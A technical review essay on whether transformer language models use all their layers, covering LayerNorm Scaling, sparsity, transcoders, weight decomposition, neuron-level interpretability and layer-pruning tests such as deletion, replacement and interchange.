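*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* suggests that LayerNorm Scaling becomes less effective in larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because LayerNorm Scaling improved the loss of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model but failed to increase depth use even in a 360-million-parameter model. Training length differs more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model had about three training tokens per parameter, while the other study's 1.7-billion-parameter model had about 235. LayerNorm Scaling might help early in training and lose its advantage later, but neither study tested this.

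Initialisation is another possible reason the loss barely changed in the growth study. Sun and colleagues warn that LayerNorm Scaling works less well with scaled initialisation and recommend against combining them. When they did combine them, perplexity was only about 0.2 lower than with scaled initialisation alone, in models of both 130 and 250 million parameters. The growth study doesn't report its initialisation. If it used scaled initialisation, that could explain the small change in loss, but not why LayerNorm Scaling moved computation to earlier layers.

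Sun and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the result. Figliolia and Millidge come closest to defending them. They also attribute weak late layers to the growth of the stream, but they point out that LayerNorm Scaling doesn't directly control the size of an update relative to the stream. On their account, its failure is therefore no evidence against the underlying mechanism. The arithmetic for layer 64 supports them, but accepting this defence means giving up the claim that lower variance is enough to make late layers useful.

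### Sparsity and depth

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the original curse-of-depth paper, tested the variance explanation more broadly in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. They first trained models with 12 to 32 layers, keeping the width and other settings fixed but choosing the best learning rate for each depth. They counted a layer as useful if replacing it with the best-fitting linear map raised the loss by more than 10%.

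| Layers | Parameters | Useful layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers to the smallest model added only six useful ones and lowered perplexity by less than 2%. The counts are approximate, since the paper elsewhere gives the useful share in the 12-layer model as 0.75, or nine layers. A layer that fails this test may also do something important but linear. Another of the paper's measures, the average effect of skipping a layer on later updates, was also lower in deeper models. However, the paper divides this measure by the square root of the number of layers, which by itself lowers the score by 39% between 12 and 32 layers.

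Muhtar and colleagues then looked for features of ordinary training that keep the variance down. They group these under sparsity, a broad term for anything that reduces how many weights, connections or parts of the network are active. Weight decay counts because it pushes weights towards zero. Training on longer texts also counts, because attention then concentrates on a smaller share of the positions.

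Moderate sparsity was associated with lower variance and more useful layers. In a 16-layer model, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased the number of useful layers from 12 to 13 and lowered perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83. The gain of one layer is small, but if weight decay were a main reason for weak late layers, as Figliolia and Millidge propose, we would expect the number to fall.

The effect was larger in mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP into many smaller networks and run only a few of them for each token. With about a billion parameters active per token, the useful share rose from 0.81 to 0.94 and the variance fell by about two-thirds. The mixture-of-experts model had about seven times as many total parameters as the ordinary one, so its extra capacity may also have contributed.

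They also combined several of these methods in a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. At this size, going from 16 to 32 layers without other changes had reduced the useful share from 0.75 to 0.53 and accuracy on two benchmarks by half a point. The combination brought the useful share back to 0.75 and raised accuracy to more than four points above the 16-layer model's. This made the extra depth worthwhile, but too much changed at once to show that variance was responsible.

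Other runs in the same study show that lower variance is not enough to make a model use more of its depth, although the study's general conclusion favours the variance explanation. When Muhtar and colleagues raised the weight decay to 1.0, the variance fell further, but the number of useful layers dropped to 11 and perplexity rose to 15.55, which they call over-dampening. In another 16-layer model, scaled initialisation cut the variance by about a third without changing the share of useful layers.

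### Other ways to control the stream

Some newer designs do better by controlling the stream more directly. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that removing a layer from a network that normalises its main stream at intervals raised the loss more than removing one from an ordinary pre-normalised model. Figliolia and Millidge remove the part of each update that points along the stream and control the length of the rest, so that each layer turns the stream by a set amount. This lowered the training loss most in their deepest models. Both results fit the idea that late layers need enough relative influence, though each design changes more than the size of the stream.

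A stable residual stream doesn't guarantee that a model uses its depth. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports that keeping activations bounded was not enough in transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Combining pre-normalisation with scaled updates improved depth use in these models, so pre-normalisation isn't harmful in every setting. Qwen 3 32B is another counterexample, because it uses pre-normalisation and Csordás and colleagues found that all its layers were in use.

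*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper models, up to 512 layers, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalisation kept improving up to 256. One would expect the opposite if LayerNorm Scaling fixed a problem that grows with depth. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss at every depth.

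## The view that the layer is the wrong unit to explain

Some researchers think the layer is the wrong unit to study, though the remedies for idle late layers all treat it as the part to repair. Engineers build transformers from repeated layers, but nothing in training forces a model's computations to line up with those layers. A mechanism might use only a few of a layer's neurons, or start in one layer and finish ten layers later.

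In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on Python code and studied how it closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The mechanism they describe uses parts of two layers. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for one kind of mark and negative for the other. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where it raises the score of the matching mark. The mechanism needs only nine connections between individual units, and the layers in between play no part.

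Deleting layer 10 would disable this mechanism along with everything else the layer does. The damage would reflect the combined importance of many unrelated functions, so deleting one layer could do as much damage as deleting another that had nothing in common with it. Results from ordinary models also suggest that the layer is the wrong unit. Three heads accounted for most of what the second layer's attention does when Llama 2-7B joins word pieces, and many of the paths Llama 3.1 8B uses to retrieve facts skip layers.

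### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being inside a quotation, that the model represents as a direction in its activations.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$. In GPT-2 small, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream, a typical cosine is about 0.036, so an active feature shifts the reading of an unrelated one by about 3.6% of the active feature's strength. If $k$ unrelated features of strength 1 are active together, the interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is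 0.11 for ten features and 0.72 for 400. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), from Anthropic's interpretability team, compares this to compressed sensing, which can recover a long signal from a few measurements if most of the signal is zero.

If features are in superposition, each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features. The amount of mixing may depend on the layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested over 100 features in seven models and reports that early layers use combinations of neurons to represent many features, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to one feature of the wider context.

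### Transcoders and replacement models

To separate mixed features, researchers often train a second network. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, approximate an MLP with a transcoder, a wider network in which few units are active at once. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

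where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and each entry of $z$ is the strength of one learned feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes differences from the MLP's output, and the second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength. Suppose that activating a feature at strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.2, so using the feature lowers the total loss, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.4 and training will tend to switch the feature off or weaken it. A higher $\lambda$ gives a simpler but less accurate account of the MLP.

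An ordinary transcoder stays within one layer. A cross-layer transcoder has features that take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat m_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{k\to l}\, z_k,$$

where $\hat m_l$ is the estimated MLP output at layer $l$ and $z_k$ holds the features at layer $k$. If several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, one feature can stand for all of them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt and drew the result as a graph.

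*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes two versions of the replacement. The full replacement model replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate. The local replacement model adds back the error $e_l = m_l - \hat m_l$ at each layer, which restores the original MLP outputs on the prompt under study.

The local model therefore matches the original by construction, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Suppose an MLP adds 3.0 to the logit of the correct answer, and the transcoder's features supply 1.8 of this. The error term supplies the other 1.2, so 40% of the contribution has no explanation. If a researcher switches off an earlier feature, the stored error remains 1.2, although the actual error might have changed.

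The full model is a fairer test. According to the Knowledge Atlas summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most probable token as the original model on 50% of prompts. That is low for a complete account of the MLPs, but errors accumulate over 18 layers. If each layer's approximation independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, the whole stack would do so only about half the time. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

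A replacement can also match the original's behaviour while computing it differently. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes logical functions by a known method. The transcoders sometimes replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, and the sparsity penalty encouraged this.

Suppose that one layer detects "A and B" and the next combines the result with C. A faithful transcoder needs two active features when all three are present. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single early feature for "A, B and C" that writes both layers' outputs, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. This transcoder produces the right outputs but suggests that the second step does not depend on the first. Changing the first layer's output could expose the mistake, because it would alter the original model's answer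 but not the replacement's.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In some cases, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. This weakens one argument for the view, because a method that uses features that write to many layers, and a penalty that favours such features, will tend to find layer-skipping mechanisms whether or not the model has them.

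### Splitting the weights into components

Transcoders imitate what an MLP does without showing how its weights do it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (V_c\cdot x)\,U_c.$$

Each piece of the matrix, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction $V_c$ in the input and adds a multiple of one direction $U_c$ to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An extra term makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original matrix.

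The decomposition's components must add up to the original weights, and each should be simple. As few as possible should matter on any one input, and those few must be enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others remain.

The method estimates each component's importance $g_c$ on a given text, from 0 to 1, and then multiplies the component by a factor between $g_c$ and 1. A component with importance 1 is unchanged, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Training penalises the estimates if this scaling changes the model's predictions.

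An earlier version of the method chose the factors at random, which can miss unimportant-looking components that cancel each other. Suppose that on some text, 500 such components each raise a logit by 0.1 and another 500 each lower it by 0.1. Keeping or removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged. Scaling each one by an independent random factor between 0 and 1 typically changes it by about 0.9. Removing only the 500 that lower the logit would raise it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging ablations during training. The search can't try every combination, but a decomposition that survives it is less likely to depend on hidden cancellation.

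Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One pair of pieces detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also rewrote part of the model's handling of emotion words by hand. The pieces they found in attention layers, including the ones for attending to the previous token, typically spanned several heads. This suggests that an attention head can be the wrong unit too, because one computation may be spread over several heads in the same layer.

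The evidence for mechanisms that cross layers is weaker. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and joining subcomponents from different matrices requires an extra clustering step that Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used. They traced links between layers with graphs for particular behaviours, such as closing brackets. They also assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and if that is false, no decomposition of this kind will be right.

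The method has had difficulty in at least one other setting. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to replace single matrices in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 models. The original version did not reproduce the models' predictions closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, but a modified version did. Yan and colleagues propose a competing method, which approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. At the same accuracy, their method generally needed fewer connections per circuit than transcoders or the modified decomposition, and less than 1% of the training data those methods used.

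### Models trained with few connections

Gao and colleagues train a model with very few connections instead of decomposing an ordinary one. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

They tested 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest set of units that could perform each task well when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the units in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, so those units were necessary as well as sufficient.

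Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict a failure they had not yet observed. The model determines whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05. The model should therefore misclassify nesting in long lists, and it did, even with all its units intact. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting new behaviour supports a mechanism more strongly than fitting the cases from which the researchers derived it.

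Even in sparse models, most individual weights lack a simple explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it this way leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

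In ordinary dense models, a single weight is usually too small a unit to explain, even if a layer is too large. On fresh text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 9.6% in another sparse model. The figure was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the latter, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, which is also dense.

It is uncertain how much sparse models reveal about ordinary ones, since sparse models are trained in a way that forces them to use small circuits. They also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary model's ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial solution, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before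 each sublayer. The results are preliminary.

### Links between attention heads

More direct evidence about connections between layers comes from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Wang measured how well what one component can add to the stream matches what a later component responds to, using only the weights. If $W$ is the first component's output matrix and $R$ is the second's input matrix, the coupling coefficient is

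$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. An angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5, compared with a chance level of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

Wang computed the coefficient for every possible pair of components in seven models. Between 70% and 89% of pairs of heads had coefficients far from what chance would produce. Some of these pairs were strongly coupled, and others were less aligned than random directions would be. Many of the strong links spanned several layers, and the heads formed communities.

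One community contained all five induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It also contained two of the three "name-mover" heads that copy the correct name in the Mary and John task. In GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers identified these heads, the name-movers sit several layers above the induction heads. Ablating the community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text.

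The result shows that researchers can find heads that matter for a task using only the weights, without any examples of the task. It doesn't show that the whole community works as a unit, since removing just the five induction heads might cause most of the damage. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but not which ones a model uses on a given text.

In a second experiment, more relevant to layers, Wang combined the coefficients of all the heads to find two directions in the stream that seemed critical for this copying. Deleting only those two directions removed 82–96% of the ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A researcher who removed one layer at a time could easily miss a dependence on directions that many layers share.

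### The return to neurons

By late 2026, some researchers were arguing that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier that had supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now calls the superposition reading a mistake, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons.

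Cammarata improved the network's architecture and retrained it at the same size on the same data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

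In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers before it contributes to the stream:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w.$$

The vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed weights. SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add $w$ or subtract it. These two signs, or poles, may have different uses. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how broadly one defines a job and on how many weak activations one counts.

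Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles what activates a specialised neuron.

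In a second, harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) classifies a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

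They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This finding bears most directly on whether layers matter, because it suggests that the meaning belongs to a direction in the stream rather than to the layer that wrote it. It might also help explain why models still work when layers are swapped. But moving the output shows only that other layers can use it. The same neuron might not activate on the right texts if it received its input elsewhere in the stack.

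Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model answered a factual question incorrectly. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap argue that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Part of their evidence comes from the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues' corrected form of the logit lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy token positions can corrupt the average the J-lens relies on, so individual J-lens readings are less certain than the ablation results.

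In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons, without further training, to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### Objections to the neuron results

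In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a good account of neurons should hold in unfamiliar situations, where models are most likely to behave unexpectedly. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on tokens that trigger odd behaviour, on attempts to bypass safety training, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that fits ordinary web pages could miss a rare use of the same neuron, and testing on more such pages wouldn't reveal it. However, this objection doesn't show that the results fail on the unusual text.

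inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models. The limit on the rise in loss was the same 2.9%, and the question was how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
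| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for every token. Each neuron might have a clear description, but together the descriptions would not give a short account of the layer. The study also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes the shared expert that runs on every token.

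Both studies measure an ablation's effect by the average loss, which can hide changes that cancel out. A 2.9% rise in loss also doesn't guarantee that the model still produces its answers in the same way.

Older evidence from image models also counts against neurons as the unit to explain. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image classifier AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata argues that old designs produced much of the mess.

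Every method here can produce an explanation that is plausible but wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper describes cases where probes, learned features and even causal analyses produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights. It argues that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives. For a proposed circuit, one could run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and check whether the result is equally convincing.

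### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the team wants better ways to monitor their internal activations. The team also has to investigate incidents in which models behaved badly. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

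These decisions are weak evidence about which unit is right, because a team can change its priorities for practical reasons even if its units are sound. The main neuron studies also appeared only weeks before Lindsey's announcement, so researchers had not had time to test whether the results hold more widely.

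## Whether a layer is redundant or only looks so under one test

A language model may still answer exam questions almost as well as before after a quarter of its layers are deleted, and even researchers who would rather explain neurons or weights have to account for this. There is a different explanation under each of the four views. The deleted layers might have made corrections that their neighbours also make, belonged to a stage with layers to spare, done little because of how the model was trained, or contained mechanisms that the exam questions never used. These explanations are hard to choose between because a layer that looks redundant under one test can look essential under another.

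### The pruning results of 2024

Two papers made the result widely known. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by how far it turns the residual stream. Their score, Block Influence, is

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right],$$

averaged over the tokens of unlabelled text. If the stream has a cosine similarity of 0.9 before and after a layer, the layer's score is 0.1. They deleted the layers with the lowest scores and did no further training. With nine of its 32 layers gone, Llama 2-7B scored 44.0% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 45.4% before. Over 13 benchmarks it kept 86% of its average score.

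Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a block of $n$ consecutive layers. They chose the starting layer $l$ that gave the smallest angle between the stream entering the block and the stream leaving it:

$$d(l, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}\right).$$

A block of layers can behave differently from its individual layers. Five layers that each turn the stream by 10 degrees could turn it by 50 degrees in total, or they could partly cancel and leave it close to its original direction. Block Influence gives the five layers the same scores in both cases.

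After each removal, Gromov and colleagues healed the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to 25%, the chance level for four options. This happened when they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The next-token loss of the healed models rose slowly and steadily through the same points, but without healing, it jumped at about the fractions where accuracy collapsed.

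A model's exam score can stay the same even when pruning makes its predictions much worse. Men and colleagues also pruned a compressed version of Llama 2-7B, and its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8 while its MMLU score stayed at 43%. Suppose a model gives the answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and A is correct. Pruning might reduce these to 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 and spread the rest over irrelevant tokens. The model still ranks A first of the four and gets the question right, but its loss on that token has risen from 0.51 to 3.51 nats.

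Gromov and colleagues offer two interpretations, and their results fit both. Current training may make poor use of the deeper layers, or the shallower layers may store most of the knowledge that exam questions test. The first is the view that deep layers are idle, and the second is closer to the view that layers do different jobs.

Men and colleagues report a result that favours testing units smaller than a layer. Deleting the last layer of Llama 2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention sublayer raised it to 7.65, and deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35. A single importance score for the layer would hide this difference between its parts.

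### Four tests of redundancy

Deletion removes a layer. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, so the first layer runs twice and the second doesn't run. Interchange swaps two layers, so both still run, but in reverse order. Weight averaging gives both positions the average of the two layers' weights.

A toy example shows how the first three tests can give different results. Suppose the stream is a single number, 10, layer A adds 3, and layer B subtracts 1.

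| Test | Layers that run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 12 |
| Deletion of B | A | 13 |
| Replacement of B by A | A, A | 16 |
| Replacement of A by B | B, B | 8 |
| Interchange | B, A | 12 |

Interchange makes no difference here, although the layers do opposite things. It does make a difference when one layer's update depends on the other's. If B doubled the stream instead, the normal order would give 26 and the reverse order 23. If A and B both added 3, replacement and interchange would change nothing, but deleting either layer would lower the result by 3, so a layer can matter to the output even when another layer is a perfect substitute for it.

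Weight averaging can fail even for two layers that compute the same function. Suppose one MLP has a neuron that copies feature 1 followed by a neuron that copies feature 2, and a second MLP has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the weights gives two identical neurons that each respond to a mixture of both features. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the averaged MLP writes both features at strength 0.5.

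Garcia compares the tests on real models. Let $p$ be the intact model's prediction, $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ the prediction with layer $j$'s weights copied into position $i$, and $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ the prediction with the two layers swapped. The two distances, averaged over a set of prompts, are

$$d_{\mathrm{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\; \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\Big),$$

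$$d_{\mathrm{inter}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}).$$

Interchange is usually the gentler test, for a reason that has little to do with whether the layers are alike. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the updates of two neighbouring layers, and let $J_i$ and $J_j$ describe how each update responds to a small change in the stream. For small updates, the three tests change the stream by approximately

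$$\text{interchange: } J_i g_j - J_j g_i, \qquad \text{deletion of } j\text{: } -g_j - J_j g_i, \qquad \text{replacement of } j\text{: } g_i - g_j + (J_i - J_j)\,g_i.$$

Suppose that both updates have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that a change in a layer's input changes its update by about a tenth as much. Interchange then changes the stream by at most 0.2, deletion by about 1 and replacement by about 1.4. Layers with small updates will tend to pass the interchange test whatever they compute, which weakens the evidence from neighbour swaps such as those of Lad and colleagues.

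The same arithmetic applies to the view that layers make similar corrections. If each layer adds a noisy estimate of one shared vector, replacing a layer with its neighbour changes only the noise, while deleting it also removes the shared part. Replacement should then do less harm than deletion if the shared part is larger than the noise. Liu and colleagues found that the updates are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the shared part is smaller.

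### Every pair of layers in GPT-2 Medium

In GPT-2 Medium, 98 pairs of layers had a replacement distance below 0.1 nats, but only 18 of them were below 0.05, Garcia's threshold for calling two layers strongly similar. Even the closest pair, the fifth and sixth layers, averaged 0.036 nats but reached 0.25 on its worst prompt.

The other tests gave different results for this pair. Putting averaged weights in both positions produced a divergence of 1.85 nats, 51 times the replacement distance. Deleting the sixth layer raised perplexity by 5.1%, less than running the fifth layer's weights in both positions (6.6%) or the sixth layer's weights in both (5.5%). A copy of the most similar layer was slightly worse than no layer. If these layers share a correction, it is too small for a copy to be useful.

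Similarity under replacement also predicted little about how much deleting a layer would raise perplexity. Deleting the sixteenth layer, which was in none of the ten most similar pairs, raised perplexity by 5.4%, and deleting one layer at random raised it by 5.2% on average. Over all 276 pairs, Garcia found a rank correlation of −0.23 between the distance and the increase in perplexity from deleting whichever layer of the pair raised it less. Garcia takes this as evidence that the distance is a useful predictor, but the negative sign means that deleting that layer tended to raise perplexity slightly more when the pair was more similar.

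For the closest pair of layers, Garcia gives 0.036 as the larger of the distances in the two directions and 0.001 as their average. These can't both be right, because the larger of two positive numbers is at most twice their average, so the reported distances need checking. Both measures rank the pairs in nearly the same order, so the claim that middle layers resemble each other most is safer than any count of pairs below a threshold.

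Deleting the sixth, fourteenth and sixteenth layers separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17.0%, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. A layer whose deletion barely affects the intact model may matter more once other layers are gone, as one would expect if layers partly compensate for each other.

### Where the tests disagree about pruning

For larger models, Garcia used each distance to decide which layers to delete. Garcia scored each layer by its distance to its closest partner and deleted the lowest-scoring layers first.

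In Qwen3-8B, 18 of the 102 pairs of layers at most three apart had an interchange distance below 0.1 nats, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26 (counting from 0) had the lowest interchange distance, 0.056, but their replacement distance was 0.334. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05, and the interchange distance was lower than the replacement distance for all 31.

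| Model and layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one | +2.5% | +11.2% | +6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, three | +10.2% | +48.1% | +17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one | +9.2% | +9.2% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | +40.3% | +39.1% | +40.4% |

The percentages are increases in perplexity on Wikipedia text. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the three layers chosen by replacement raised perplexity almost five times as much as deleting the three chosen by interchange. But the interchange figure of 10.2% comes from a version that chose only among layers 15 to 21. When Garcia spread the deletions across the stack, the increase was 15.3%, not much better than with the random choice. The clearest result for this model is that replacement was a bad way to choose layers. It selected layers 28, 31 and 32, which have fairly close substitutes but evidently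 contribute something the model needs.

In Llama-3.1-8B the two methods did equal damage, but replacement selected layers 9, 10 and 11, while interchange selected 24, 25 and 26. SLEB, an older method that deletes one layer at a time and measures the damage again after each step, selected layers 10, 11 and 25 and raised perplexity by only 28.3%. Testing deletion directly therefore seems to be the best way to find out which layers can be deleted.

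Across neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, however, replacement distance was a better predictor than interchange distance (rank correlation 0.78 versus 0.62) of how much deleting a layer would harm the model. Garcia used less text for this check than for the pruning runs. The correlation also covers every layer, so a measure can order most layers well and still choose the wrong few to prune.

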